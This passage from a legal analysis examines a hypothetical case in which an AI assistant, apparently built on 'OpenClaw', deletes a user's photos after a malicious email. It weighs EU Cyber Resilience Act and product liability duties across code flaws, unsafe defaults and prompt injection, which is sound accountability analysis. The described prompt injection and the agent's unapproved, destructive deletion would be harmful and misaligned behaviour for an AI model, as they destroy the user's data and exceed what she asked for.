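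If Marta could restore the photos from a free backup, she would have no material loss to claim for under the directive. If the attachment had destroyed her work files, or if the criminal had copied her photos without damaging them, she would need to rely on other laws. If the vendor were outside the EU, she could also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

If the attack had happened in early 2027, soon after she bought the assistant, the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to fix the flaw would not yet have applied. The company would still have had to report the attack and could have been liable for the damage.

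The answers become less certain if the cause is a default setting or prompt injection.

| Cause of the damage | What must the vendor change? | Must it report the attack? | Is it liable to Marta? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in OpenClaw's code | The code in its product | Yes | Very probably |
| An unsafe default from OpenClaw | The setting | Probably | Probably |
| Prompt injection that crosses no boundary | The agent's permissions or protections | Unclear | Possibly |

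Suppose first that the assistant deleted the photos because it ran commands without approval and had no sandbox. OpenClaw would regard this as normal behaviour for a trusted operator. But the German company sold the product to an ordinary customer, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires a secure default configuration. A warning in the manual wouldn't be enough for the company to escape liability, because under the directive's recitals a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. If Marta had turned off a protection herself, the company would have a better defence.

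Now suppose the company had chosen sensible defaults, but the email led the model to delete the photos with a tool it had permission to use. OpenClaw would close the report because the attack crossed no boundary. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability more broadly, as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. That could include an assistant's tendency to follow instructions in malicious emails. If so, the company would have to report an attack on a weakness that OpenClaw doesn't count as a vulnerability.

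Marta's claim would depend on how much safety the public is entitled to expect from such an assistant. The company could argue that no model resists every injection. Marta could answer that the danger was well known and that the company could have required approval before the assistant deleted anything. The recitals give her some support, because under them a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. That passage is mainly about products that learn after sale, so a court would have to decide whether it also covers an agent that follows a stranger's instructions.
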